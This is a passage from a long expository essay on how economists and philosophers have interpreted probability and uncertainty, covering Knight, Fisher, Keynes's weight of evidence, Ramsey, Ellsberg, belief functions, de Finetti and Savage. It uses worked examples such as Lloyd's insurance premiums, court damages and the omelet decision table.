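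Fisher also rejected Venn's definition as circular, because we can say only that the frequency in a long run will probably come close to the probability, and this uses the word being defined. He did not think that repeating an event "under precisely the same conditions" would help. If two evenly matched wrestlers met again under literally the same conditions, the same man would win every time. He accepted that insurers rely on statistics, but only as data for an estimate, since their examiners also look at the particular building or ship. Even the one-in-36 probability of a double six depends on somebody's opinion that the faces of each die are equally likely.

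Knight conceded that most decisions rest on estimates, and that Fisher's claim would be true if "estimate" covered the certainty that a perfect die favours no face. But he thought so broad a use of the word hid real differences, which he illustrated with an urn of red and black balls. Someone who knows only that both colours are present has to bet as if the chances were even. Someone who has looked inside without being allowed to count can make an estimate. Someone who has counted three red balls to every black one knows the probability and is ignorant only of which ball will come out.

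Fisher could have accepted these differences and still said that each person's number measures that person's ignorance, because his theory is about what a probability means and Knight's three kinds are mainly about what supports the number. They did disagree about whether chance exists in the world, since Fisher thought an omniscient being would find none and Knight's a priori kind requires some. They also disagreed about whether a person makes one estimate or two, because Fisher recognised only the feeling of probability itself.

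In practice, Knight's and Fisher's views were close. In *The Nature of Capital and Income*, the book Knight was criticising, Fisher had already separated the risks that businesses can put on a statistical basis, and so insure, from the rest, which they often shift to speculators. He later wrote in *The Theory of Interest* that people can measure the chances in games and insurance accurately, but cannot measure most economic risks so readily. Someone who believes that all probability is subjective can therefore draw much the same practical line as Knight.

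### Risk and uncertainty

In chapter VIII, Knight reduced his three kinds to two. He used "risk" for a priori and statistical probabilities, where people know how the outcomes are distributed in a group of instances, either by calculation or from records. He used "uncertainty" for estimates, where people don't know the distribution, usually because the situation is so close to unique that they can't group it with others.

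The division matters in business because grouping similar risks makes the total loss more predictable. Suppose each of 100,000 similar houses has a 1 in 200 chance of burning down in a year, and the fires are independent. A single owner loses either a house or nothing, but an insurer of all the houses expects 500 fires, and in about 19 years out of 20 the number will fall between 456 and 544. The insurer can therefore charge each owner slightly more than one two-hundredth of the value of a house, and the danger of fire becomes a regular cost, like the champagne maker's broken bottles. The manufacturer cannot do this with his expansion because he has no group of similar cases to average over. If he judges the market better than his competitors do, he makes a profit, and if he judges it worse, he bears the loss.

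Knight added that the distinction makes no difference to someone who treats a single case as isolated. Such a person acts on a three-in-five chance in the same way whether it comes from a table of records or from an opinion about his own judgment. But Knight doubted that sensible people often treat a case as completely isolated, except when their life or whole fortune is at stake.

He also suggested calling the probabilities in cases of risk "objective" and those in cases of uncertainty "subjective". These labels can be confusing, because he held that people act on their subjective confidence under both risk and uncertainty. He called a probability "subjective" when there was no good class of similar cases to base it on.

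### What scholars have made of Knight

Runde (1998), in *Clarifying Frank Knight's Discussion of the Meaning of Risk and Uncertainty*, found an "elementary confusion" in Knight's formulation. Gerrard (2022), in *The Road Less Travelled*, explains the charge with Runde's example of a weighted die. Its throws are as uniform as those of a fair die, but its faces are not equally likely, so people can find their probabilities only by throwing it. An a priori probability therefore requires equally probable outcomes as well as uniform instances. This is a serious objection to putting the three kinds of probability on one scale of uniformity, because a weighted die and a fair die would have the same place on it.

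Knight could have fixed this problem with a distinction he made himself. When he defined statistical probability, he named two obstacles to calculation and said that they should be kept separate. The first is that people cannot remove every determinate difference between the instances, and the second is that they cannot list the equally probable alternatives. Both obstacles apply to fire insurance, but only the second applies to the weighted die. However, his definition of a priori probability mentions only uniformity.

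Scholars have also disagreed about what Knight meant by uncertainty. According to Langlois and Cosgel, economists have mostly read him as saying that people can assign probabilities under risk but not under uncertainty. Economists who think that people have a degree of belief about everything could then dismiss uncertainty altogether. But Knight contradicts this reading when he writes that the manufacturer does make a judgment of probability and that this fact "can hardly be overemphasized".

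LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, proposed instead that uncertainty covers situations in which insurance markets collapse. This can happen because insured people take less care (moral hazard) or because the people most likely to suffer a loss buy the most insurance (adverse selection). This reading fits Knight's interest in business and explains why nobody will insure a manufacturer against his own bad decisions. But a 2010 article in *The Geneva Risk and Insurance Review* quotes Knight's remark that practical difficulties may prevent insurance "even where the risk is determinate", so a risk can be uninsurable without being an uncertainty in his sense.

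Langlois and Cosgel thought this reading made Knight too much like a modern theorist of markets with unequal information. The buyer of a used car may not know whether it is a bad one, but buyers and sellers agree on what a bad car is. In their view, Knight's uncertainty arises when people don't know which outcomes are possible, so they must imagine the outcomes before assigning probabilities. They cite his statement that perfect competition requires people to know all the alternatives as well as the probability of each.

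That is good evidence that Knight cared about unknown outcomes, but he defined an estimate as a case where there is no basis for classifying instances. In chapter VIII he distinguished the instances in a group from the outcomes they may have. The manufacturer might know that his expansion will either pay for itself or not, and still have no comparable expansions to count. Uncertainty in Knight's sense can therefore exist even when everyone agrees on the list of outcomes.

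Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, trace part of the confusion to the word "unmeasurable". Knight had studied logic at Cornell under James Creighton, whose textbook recommended removing an ambiguity by dividing a term into A and not-A, but warned that this division does not describe what not-A is like. They argue that Knight's contrast between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty is such a division, and that his positive definition is in chapter VII, where he classified the three kinds of probability.

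### Ludwig von Mises's class and case probability

Ludwig von Mises, Richard's brother, made a similar division in *Human Action* (1949). He used "class probability" for situations in which people know everything about how a whole class behaves, but nothing about any one member except that it belongs to the class. His example is a lottery in which five of ninety tickets will win. "Case probability" applies when people know some of the factors that will determine a particular event but not others. He also discussed a doctor who knows that 70 per cent of patients with a disease recover. If the doctor says that a patient's probability of recovery is 0.7, this should mean only that about seven in ten such patients recover.

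Gerrard equates class probability with Knight's statistical probability, and case probability with his uncertainty. The first match is imperfect, because nobody needs records to know the chances in the lottery, so Knight would have called them a priori. Ludwig von Mises also assigned class probability to the natural sciences and case probability to the study of human action, while Knight allowed every gradation between the two kinds.

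The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe (2007), in *The Limits of Numerical Probability*, read both Knight and Ludwig as followers of the frequency theory. Mises Daily's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Economic Organization* defends most of this reading and suggests that "case non-probability" would be a better name for Ludwig's "case probability". But Ludwig also wrote that only a preoccupation with mathematics could make people think probability always means frequency. Gerrard objects that, to read them this way, Hoppe had to dismiss Knight's a priori kind as a slip and largely ignore case probability.

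Hoppe argued that human actions cannot form a proper class because we always know more about an action than that it belongs to the class, and this extra knowledge changes the frequency. The same is true of Mr. X, whose doctor may know that he smokes, but insurers still form useful classes of men like him. Hoppe presumed that Knight shared his view of human action. Knight probably didn't, because his argument about track records treats one person's decisions as a class.

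## Keynes on the weight of evidence and probabilities without numbers

Knight sorted probabilities by how similar the cases in a class are. In the same year, 1921, the Cambridge economist John Maynard Keynes published a theory in which probability does not depend on classes. He had been working on it since his 1908 fellowship dissertation, and he saw it as an extension of logic. Logicians usually ask whether premises prove a conclusion, while Keynes asked how far they support it when they fall short of proof.

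Keynes (1921), in *The Meaning of Probability*, the opening chapter of his *Treatise on Probability*, defined probability as a relation between two sets of propositions. If knowing the evidence h would justify a rational belief of degree α in the conclusion a, then the probability of a relative to h is α, which he wrote as a/h = α. Calling a conclusion probable without mentioning any evidence is like calling a place three miles distant without saying from where. People with different evidence can assign different probabilities to the same conclusion, but the probability relative to any given evidence, like Carnap's inductive probability, does not depend on what anyone thinks. Later evidence gives a new probability without showing that the earlier one was wrong, just as arriving at a place does not show that it was never three miles away.

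Each row in the table of death rates for Mr. X then gives a probability relative to the facts in that row, much as in Hájek's later proposal. Keynes thus made the ground of a probability part of its interpretation. Broad (1922), in *Critical Notice*, called the book the best treatise on the logical foundations of the subject. He had gone through the proofs of its early parts with Keynes and Bertrand Russell in 1914.

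Nothing in the definition requires a degree of support to be a number, and Keynes thought that it usually isn't one.

### Prices at Lloyd's and damages in court

Keynes held that a probability can be given an exact number only when the alternatives cover every possibility, exclude one another and are equally probable, as with dice and lotteries. Most evidence favours some alternatives over others, but nobody can say by how much.

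An old rule, which Keynes named the Principle of Indifference, seemed to offer a way round this. It makes alternatives equally probable whenever we know no reason to prefer one of them. If we know nothing about the colour of a book, the rule gives "the book is red" a probability of one half, because the book either is or is not red. It gives "the book is black" and "the book is blue" one half each for the same reason, but three mutually exclusive alternatives cannot all have a probability of one half. Keynes kept the principle only for alternatives that do not divide into further alternatives of the same kind, and only where the evidence bears on each of them in the same way.

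Keynes used the case of the *Waratah*, a ship that disappeared in South African waters, to answer the objection that underwriters at Lloyd's of London will insure almost anything and so put numbers on almost any risk. Underwriters kept quoting rates to reinsure her. The rates rose as time passed, fell when ships went out to search, rose again when somebody found nameless wreckage, and fell when people remembered that thirty years earlier a ship had drifted for two months, helpless but not badly damaged. On different days the rate stood at 75, 83 and 78 per cent. It was obvious which way each piece of news should move the rate, but nothing determined how far, so Keynes concluded that the figures were, within wide limits, arbitrary.

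Underwriters can make money without knowing the probabilities. On 23 August 1912, Lloyd's quoted premiums of 60 per cent for cover that paid in full if Woodrow Wilson won the American presidential election, 30 per cent for William Taft and 20 per cent for Theodore Roosevelt. A broker who sold £100 of cover against each result would collect £110 and pay out £100 whichever of the three won, however badly the rates matched their chances. If many customers wanted cover against a Wilson victory, that rate would go up even if his chance of winning had not changed. At most, a premium shows that the underwriter thinks the probability is lower than the premium rate.

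Judges sometimes have to name a figure too. *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911) arose from a *Daily Express* beauty contest with theatrical engagements as prizes. About 6,000 women sent in photographs, readers voted by district, and Seymour Hicks was to interview the fifty women with the most votes and choose twelve. Miss Chaplin came first in her district but did not get a reasonable opportunity to attend, so she sued for the loss of her chance, and the jury awarded her £100. On appeal, Hicks's counsel argued that the chance was incalculable because it depended on Hicks's taste. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams replied that twelve prizes among about fifty competitors made the average chance about one in four, and that a lack of precision did not excuse a wrongdoer from paying damages.

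Keynes thought that this was rough justice and not a measurement. The full evidence included what people knew of Hicks's taste and the fact that Miss Chaplin had come first in her district, which made her chance better than that of competitors who had not, though nobody could say by how much. The court obtained a number by ignoring these facts. Her probability of winning was 12/50 given only that she was one of fifty competitors for twelve prizes, but given everything known about her, it was higher than some of the others' and had no numerical value. Keynes added that the jury could not have used this arithmetic anyway, because no fair estimate of a prize came to as much as £400.

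Another judge refused to put a figure on the loss. A breeder had lost the stud services of the racehorse Cyllene when the owner sold the horse abroad. The breeder claimed the 700 guineas he would normally have made from a foal. Mr Justice Jelf listed what could have gone wrong, from a barren mare to a sickly foal, and awarded him nominal damages of one shilling.

### Ranking without measuring

Some probabilities without numbers can still be ranked. Brushwork typical of a certain artist makes it more probable that he painted a picture, but it makes no sense to ask whether it makes this twice or three times as probable. Ranking is easiest when two arguments have the same conclusion and one has all the evidence of the other plus a further favourable fact.

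Keynes thought that other pairs of probabilities could not be ranked. He imagined three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. One set contains more experiments, another varies the irrelevant conditions more carefully, and the third supports a generalisation of wider scope. He saw no answer to which generalisation is the most probable. The same problem can arise in everyday decisions. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor as likely as not.

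Keynes compared probabilities to similarities between books. A book bound in blue morocco leather and one in red calf are both more like a book in red morocco than a book in blue calf is. But there may be no answer to which of the two is closer to the red morocco, because one differs from it in colour and the other in leather. In the same way, Keynes pictured many paths leading from impossibility to certainty. We can compare two probabilities when they lie on the same path, and the numerical probabilities all lie on a single path. The paths may cross, so a probability without a number can still be greater or less than one with a number. Charles Darwin once said of a conversation with the geologist Charles Lyell that he thought himself no more likely to be right on nearly all points than to toss heads twenty times running. Keynes took this as an upper limit, about one in a million, on a probability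 that had no number.

Keynes thought that people who say every probability has a number, though we often don't know it, confuse two kinds of ignorance. If we reason badly, we can fail to see how strongly our evidence supports a conclusion, and then the probability really is unknown to us. If we instead lack evidence, such as the statistics of deaths by lightning, finding it will give us a new probability relative to better evidence, not reveal the one we had before. Von Mises, by contrast, held that Napoleon's existence has no probability because it belongs to no series. For Keynes, the evidence that Napoleon existed supports the conclusion very strongly, and that support is a probability whether or not it has a number.

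### The weight of evidence

A probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence. Keynes noticed that arguments also differ in how much relevant evidence they contain, and he called this amount their weight. Speaking loosely, he said that probability measures the difference between the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and weight measures their sum.

He illustrated this with two urns. The first is known to contain black and white balls in equal numbers. The proportions in the second are unknown, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but the argument for that probability has more weight with the first urn.

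Coin tosses show a similar contrast numerically. Five heads in 10 tosses and 500 heads in 1,000 both give an estimate of 0.5 for the long-run frequency of heads. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true frequency at least 95 times in 100. The interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.81 after 10 tosses and from about 0.47 to 0.53 after 1,000. Ten more tosses, all heads, would raise the estimate based on 10 tosses to 0.75 but the one based on 1,000 only to 0.505.

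Keynes distinguished the weight of evidence from the width of an interval, though greater weight often comes with a narrower interval. For example, the evidence might allow a quantity to be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, with 5 the most probable. If new evidence then rules out 6 and 7, we know more, but the remaining values can be more spread out. An argument with more weight is also no more likely to be right, because each probability correctly reflects how far its own evidence supports the conclusion.

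Relevant evidence always adds weight, but it can move the probability in either direction. In the table for Mr. X, the probability that he survives the year is 0.989 given only that he is an insured man of his age. When the company learns that he smokes, the weight rises and the probability falls to 0.983. When it learns that he is also married, the weight rises again and so does the probability, to 0.986.

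More evidence can also stop someone from putting an exact number on a probability. The historian Edward Gibbon worked out his prospects of life from actuarial tables. Keynes remarked that if a doctor had examined Gibbon, his prospects would have become better or worse, but he could no longer have calculated them so exactly. The tables gave a precise figure because they left out nearly everything about Gibbon, so a precise number can be a sign that somebody has used little evidence.

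Keynes was unsure how the weight of evidence should affect decisions. It seemed to him that, other things being equal, people should prefer the course whose results they know most about. They should often collect more evidence before acting, but he could find no principle for deciding when to stop. He experimented with a coefficient, 2pw/((1 + q)(1 + w)), where p is the probability of gaining some good, q is 1 − p and w is the weight on a scale from 0 to 1. The coefficient equals 1 when both p and w are 1, and it falls as either falls. But he had already argued that weights can seldom be compared, let alone placed on a scale, and he doubted that any such formula could solve the problem.

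### "We simply do not know"

Sixteen years later, in *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) applied these ideas to the economy. He complained that economists treated risks as if an actuary could compute them all. By "uncertain" he meant more than "less than certain", so roulette was not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy was slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, when a new invention would become obsolete, and the position of private owners of wealth in 1970. For these, he wrote, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

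People must still act, and Keynes thought that they rely on conventions to behave as if they had made the calculation. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than past experience suggests, that current prices correctly reflect future prospects, and that other people are probably better informed than they are. Because these conventions have little basis, they can collapse suddenly when the news changes.

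The word "calculable" and the scale from roulette to war suggest that by "we simply do not know" Keynes meant only that no probability can be calculated for such events, though readers often take him to mean that nothing can be said about them. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, describes uncertainty in Keynes as a matter of degree, and says he explained how people can still establish grounds for belief by drawing on weight and on several strands of reasoning. By the standards of the *Treatise*, somebody in 1937 could have judged that Germany's march into the Rhineland the year before had made a European war more probable, without being able to give a number.

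### Ramsey's objection

The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey criticized Keynes's theory in *Truth and Probability* (1926), saying that he did not perceive the probability relations Keynes described. He suspected that nobody else did either, because people agree so little about which relation holds between any two propositions. He compared this to everyone knowing the laws of geometry but nobody being able to tell whether a given object was round or square.

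A logical relation should be easiest to see in the simplest cases, but nobody claims to know what probability "this is red" gives to "that is blue". People agree that a coin has a probability of one half of landing heads, but none of them can say exactly what evidence this probability is relative to. To judge how far one proposition supported another, Ramsey imagined knowing only the first and asked himself how confident he would be in the second, rather than contemplating the two propositions.

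Ramsey also questioned Keynes's argument from insurance. If the rates on the *Waratah* matched the underwriters' actual beliefs, and those beliefs were not rationally determined, he argued, one could just as well conclude that beliefs always have numbers but that these numbers fail to correspond to the logical relations. The rates would then be arbitrary because of how the underwriters reasoned, and a person's belief might still be measurable. Ramsey proposed measuring it by the bets the person would accept.

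This is a serious objection to the claim that there is one correct degree of support that everyone can see. Keynes could reply that his theory requires little intuition in particular cases, because people mostly need to judge only whether a new fact supports or weakens a conclusion. People agree about that more often than about numbers, as the underwriters did about the search ships and the wreckage. But this reply is a better defense of the rankings than of the logical relations that were supposed to explain them.

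Ramsey's point about disagreement doesn't remove the case for withholding a number, either. If careful people with the same evidence can reasonably say 0.3 or 0.6, the evidence does not support 0.3 over 0.6, whether or not a logical relation exists. Either figure may accurately report what one of them believes, but that gives someone who doubts it no reason to prefer it to the other.

### Ellsberg's urns

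In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg published a choice problem that closely resembles Keynes's example of two urns. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls. The other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, draws from one of the urns and wins $100 if the ball matches. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they preferred to draw from the urn with the known proportions.

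No probabilities for the mixed urn can explain this preference if people simply want the better chance of winning. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think that the mixed urn's probability of red is below one half. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on black, they must think that the mixed urn's probability of black is below one half too. But the two probabilities must add up to 1, because one of the colours must come up. Gerrard notes that Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for situations like this, where probabilities are unknown but somebody could find them out.

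Ellsberg questioned people informally, but later laboratory experiments have repeatedly found the same pattern. It shows that many people respond to something like weight as well as to probability, but not that they are right to do so. Knight had said that someone who knows only that both colours are present has to bet as if the chances were even, and a believer in personal probability can call the preference for the known urn a mistake. Keynes's coefficient would favour that urn, but he did not prove that a rational person must use the coefficient.

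### Intervals and belief functions

Later theorists formalized the idea that evidence may not support a single number for a probability. The simplest form is an interval with a lower and an upper probability. The *Treatise* already contained a method of this sort, which Keynes developed from the work of the logician George Boole. For example, if two events have known probabilities but their connection is unknown, the probability that both happen is at most the smaller of the two probabilities and at least their sum minus 1, or zero if that is negative.

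The earlier calculation for the standby pump assumed that its two start signals fail independently. Without that assumption, the probability of losing both signals can be anywhere from 0 to 1 in 100, and the probability that the pump fails to start can be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.5 in 1,000. An engineer can therefore refuse to give the single figure of 1.6 in 1,000 and still say that the pump will very probably start.

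The election rates also give intervals if we treat each premium as a valid upper limit on that candidate's probability and assume that one of the three must win. Wilson's probability is then at most 0.6, and it is at least 0.5 because Taft's is at most 0.3 and Roosevelt's at most 0.2. Keynes would have doubted the premiums, and his doubt applies to intervals in general, because evidence too vague to fix a single number may also be too vague to fix two exact limits.

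In the version that the statistician Peter Walley developed in 1991, the limits are prices. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least for which that person would sell one. For Ellsberg's mixed urn, someone might pay up to 40 cents for a ticket on either colour and sell at no less than 60. That person would pay less for either ticket than the 50 cents that a ticket on the known urn is worth, which is the preference Ellsberg found. The higher selling price prevents a certain loss, because selling both tickets at 40 cents would bring in only 80 cents when one of them is certain to pay $1.

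Glenn Shafer's *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), which built on work by Arthur Dempster, starts from the reliability of the evidence. Suppose a captain reports seeing an overdue ship afloat, and the insurer gives a probability of 0.7 that his report is trustworthy. If it is, the ship was afloat. If it isn't, the report is no evidence that the ship was afloat or that it sank. Shafer would therefore assign a belief of 0.7 to "afloat" and 0 to "sunk", and leave 0.3 uncommitted. The interval for "afloat" is then 0.7 to 1. If another captain, with a reliability of 0.6, independently reports the same thing, both reports are untrustworthy with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the belief rises to 0.88.

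This distinguishes balanced evidence from no evidence. For Keynes's half-white urn, the belief in white and the belief in black are both 0.5, while for an urn about which we know nothing they can both be 0. The weak point is the rule for combining reports, which requires them to be independent. If both captains mistook the same passing vessel for the missing one, 0.88 is too high, which is the error Bernoulli described with the black cloak and the red hair.

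These methods show how someone can refuse a point estimate and still say something useful. A person who says the evidence does not support a particular number may still need to say whether it supports a range, a ranking or an upper limit. Even a wide range may be enough for a decision. Suppose sending another search ship is worthwhile if the missing vessel has more than a 0.05 probability of being afloat, and the evidence supports a range from 0.1 to 0.4. The owners should send the ship. If the search is so expensive that the probability would have to exceed 0.25, the range does not settle the question. Keynes thought such choices needed a direct judgment of the whole situation, though he was content to let caprice decide whether to take an umbrella.

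## The subjectivist view and Savage's limit to small worlds

Keynes left the decision to carry an umbrella to caprice, but on Ramsey's approach a person who carries one on a dry morning reveals something about how likely they think rain is. Subjectivists, who developed this approach, hold that every probability is somebody's degree of belief, even when they base it on evidence such as a pump's parts and history. A subjectivist engineer can consider the counts for the standby pump, the calculation from its parts and the maintenance man's opinion, decide how far to trust each, and settle on one number. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who came to this view independently of Ramsey, later summed it up by writing that probability does not exist.

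### Bets and sure losses

Subjectivists need a way to measure belief. Ramsey measured it by what people would do, rather than by the feeling that goes with a belief, because people often have no feeling about the things they are surest of. In his example, a traveller at a crossroads thinks she knows the right road and sees somebody across the fields whom she could ask. The surer she is, the less trouble she will take to ask. Suppose she would lose 60 minutes by taking the wrong road, and would spend at most 15 minutes getting a reliable answer. If p is her degree of belief that she has the right road, she expects to lose (1 − p) × 60 minutes by not asking. This equals 15 minutes when p = 0.75, so her degree of belief is 0.75.

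Ramsey thought money bets were in principle a sound way to measure belief, but inexact, since an extra pound matters less to a rich man and some people enjoy betting for its own sake. He therefore wanted to measure how much a person values outcomes before measuring their beliefs. He started with a proposition that the person believes to degree one half, meaning that they would be equally happy to get the better of two prizes if it is true and the worse if it is false, or the reverse. If they are indifferent between one outcome for certain and an even chance of two others, the value of the first is halfway between the values of the other two. Repeating this step builds a scale. If the person is then indifferent between an outcome worth 7 for certain and a gamble worth 10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, their degree of belief in rain is 0.7.

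These measurements do not by themselves make a person's beliefs obey the rules of probability. Ramsey and de Finetti argued that beliefs should obey them, because someone whose beliefs break the rules will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a man gives Ann and Bea each a 0.3 probability of winning a race, but gives only 0.5 to the claim that one of the two will win. He will think $30 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if Ann wins, $30 for the same ticket on Bea, and $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if either wins. A bookmaker sells him the tickets on Ann and Bea for $60 and buys the combined ticket from him for $50. If either woman wins, the man collects $100 and has to pay out $100. If neither wins, no ticket pays. He loses $10 in every case, and can avoid this only by making the third probability the sum of the other two. Subjectivists call a set of beliefs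 coherent if no combination of bets guarantees a loss in this way.

The argument assumes that the man will take either side of any bet at his stated price. Binmore (2017) doubted, in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, that any financier or industrialist had ever felt bound to do that. People can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, like the person who had different buying and selling prices for Ellsberg's mixed urn.

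Coherence is also a weak requirement. Binmore described a gambler, Alice, who feels lucky and bets at roulette accordingly. If her bets are consistent with each other, her probabilities are as good by this standard as those of someone who knows how the wheel behaves. Ramsey, who founded the betting approach, had already seen this problem and added a second standard. He argued that if someone always thinks a yellow toadstool is unwholesome when they see one, the best degree of belief for them to have is the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are. He therefore still judged beliefs by frequencies, though he did not define probability as frequency.

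### De Finetti's theorem

Frequentists could reply that a doctor who treats hundreds of similar patients is trying to discover the recovery rate, which is not anybody's belief. De Finetti's representation theorem explains how someone can reason this way without assuming that the rate exists as a physical chance.

The theorem starts from a judgment that a series of events is exchangeable, which means that its probability depends only on how many successes it contains and not on their order. For the doctor, this means that "recovered, recovered, died" is exactly as probable as "died, recovered, recovered". If she can regard the patients this way however many of them there are, then her probability for any particular sequence of n patients in which k recover must have the form

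P = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dF(θ), with θ running from 0 to 1,

where F is a distribution that spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible values of θ. She must therefore reason as if there were a fixed recovery rate θ, as if the patients recovered independently at that rate, and as if F described her beliefs about what the rate is.

To see why, suppose she will eventually treat a million patients, K of whom will recover. Since order makes no difference to her, the first n patients are like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn of a million balls, K of them white. With so many balls, replacing each one after drawing it would hardly change the probabilities, so the probability of the sequence is very nearly θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k), with θ = K divided by a million. She does not know K, so she averages over the values she thinks possible. As the number of future patients grows without limit,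 the average becomes the integral. The argument fails for short series that cannot be extended. If an urn holds one white ball and one black, the two possible orders are equally probable, but no distribution over θ makes both two white draws and two black draws impossible.

Exchangeable events are usually not independent, so the doctor can learn about the next patient from earlier ones. If F is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the probability that the first patient recovers is 1/2, and the probability that the first two both recover is ∫ θ² dθ = 1/3. If the first recovers, the probability that the second will too is therefore (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3. Bernoulli wanted to infer the contents of an urn from the draws but had no argument for doing so. De Finetti supplied one, but it requires a starting distribution F, which the theorem does not determine.

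Two doctors with different starting beliefs show how much this matters. Ada knows nothing about a new treatment and considers every recovery rate equally likely. Ben is about as confident in it as someone who started like Ada and then saw 17 patients recover and one die. After k recoveries among n patients, Ada's probability that the next patient recovers is (k + 1)/(n + 2) and Ben's is (k + 18)/(n + 20). Suppose that three patients in ten recover.

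| Patients treated | Recoveries | Ada's probability for the next patient | Ben's probability for the next patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

After ten patients they disagree almost as much as they did at the start, but after a thousand their beliefs are almost indistinguishable. In a talk published in 1962, Savage included in his account of inference how people often come to "practically identical opinions in the light of evidence".

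For rare events, even a fairly long record may be too short to bring different estimates together. The standby pump has started 60 times without failing. An engineer who begins like Ada will now put the probability of failure at the next start at 1 in 62. One who begins as if she had already seen a single failure in 500 starts will put it at 1 in 560. Both calculations are correct, and the record gives little reason to prefer one figure to the other.

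Convergence also depends on what people believe at the start. If someone gives a possibility a probability of exactly zero, no evidence will change their mind. Ada and Ben must also agree that the patients are exchangeable. If Ben thinks the later patients had a milder form of the disease, he can draw different conclusions from the same thousand cases. The choice of reference class thus reappears as a judgment about which events are alike enough for their order not to matter.

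Starting beliefs usually draw on experience too. A speaker in a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962) advised against spreading belief about a coin's bias evenly from 0 to 1, and suggested a narrow range instead. That seems right, since everyone has seen many coins and few of them were badly lopsided. Binmore did not object to justifying a starting belief by the success of similar ones in similar problems, but that justification is a frequency argument.

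### Savage's three views

Savage brought these ideas together in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), where he measured belief by choices. *The anatomy of the squizzel* (Cooke, 2004) explains the method with two lottery tickets. One pays $10,000 if France wins the next World Cup and $100 otherwise, and the other pays the same amounts on the United States. If John chooses the French ticket, he believes in a French victory at least as strongly as in an American one. Comparing the French ticket with tickets on a draw from 100 numbered balls puts a number on his belief. If he prefers the French ticket to one that wins on balls 1 to 12, but prefers a ticket that wins on balls 1 to 13 to the French one, his probability for France lies between 0.12 and 0.13.

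Savage proved that a person whose choices satisfy a few axioms acts as if he assigned one probability to each event and one value to each outcome, and chose the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. One axiom requires the person to be able to rank any two options. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires him to ignore any circumstances in which both options would give the same result.

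Savage himself broke the sure-thing principle when the French economist Maurice Allais questioned him in Paris. In a lottery with 100 tickets, option A pays $500,000 whichever ticket is drawn. Option B pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $500,000 on the other 89. Savage, like many people, preferred A. Options C and D are the same as A and B, except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, and here he preferred D. Under his principle, tickets that pay the same in both options should not affect the choice, so only tickets 1 to 11 should have mattered. On those tickets C is identical to A and D to B, so preferring A meant he should also have preferred C. Savage decided that he had made a mistake and changed his mind about C and D.

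At the start of the book, Savage divided views of probability into objectivistic, personalistic and necessary ones. On objectivistic views, such as von Mises's, probability applies to repeatable events and can be learned only by observing repetitions. On personalistic views, which include Ramsey's, de Finetti's and Savage's own, two reasonable people with the same evidence can give different probabilities. Necessary views, such as Keynes's, treat probability as a logical relation between propositions.

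Savage was classifying interpretations of probability, not kinds of evidence, so holders of all three views could use the same record of pump failures. The objectivistic view is a partial exception, because Savage's description of it also limits what counts as evidence. A personalist could use the record, the calculation from the parts, or no records at all. *On rereading Savage* (2021) notes that Savage's theory treats the toss of a fair coin and the re-election of Donald Trump in the same way.

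People often confuse these meanings. Binmore accused modern economists of treating Savage's personal probabilities, which may differ from person to person, as logical probabilities, which must be the same for everybody. An economist who speaks of the rational probability of a recession may have only a consistent set of bets to support it.

### Look before you leap

Savage's theory describes a choice as a table with a column for each possible state of the world and a row for each available act. In his best-known example, a man making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. He can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

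| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet (10) | No omelet, five good eggs wasted (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted (7.5) | Five-egg omelet (8) |

The man should use the bowl if his probability that the egg is rotten is below 1/8, use the saucer if it is between 1/8 and 0.6, and throw the egg away if it is above 0.6. The table works because it includes everything that matters to the decision and leaves out the rest of his life.

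Savage contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first would require a person to list every policy they could follow for the rest of their life, consider how each would turn out in every possible state of the world, and choose one today. Savage called this utterly ridiculous because nobody could come close to doing it. He thought people could not even plan a picnic or play chess this way.

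Savage proposed dealing with one limited problem at a time, in what he called a small world, where a person can consider the consequences of each option before choosing. The omelet table is a small world, and the full problem it simplifies is the grand world. He could give no rules for choosing a small world and thought the choice was a matter of judgment and experience.

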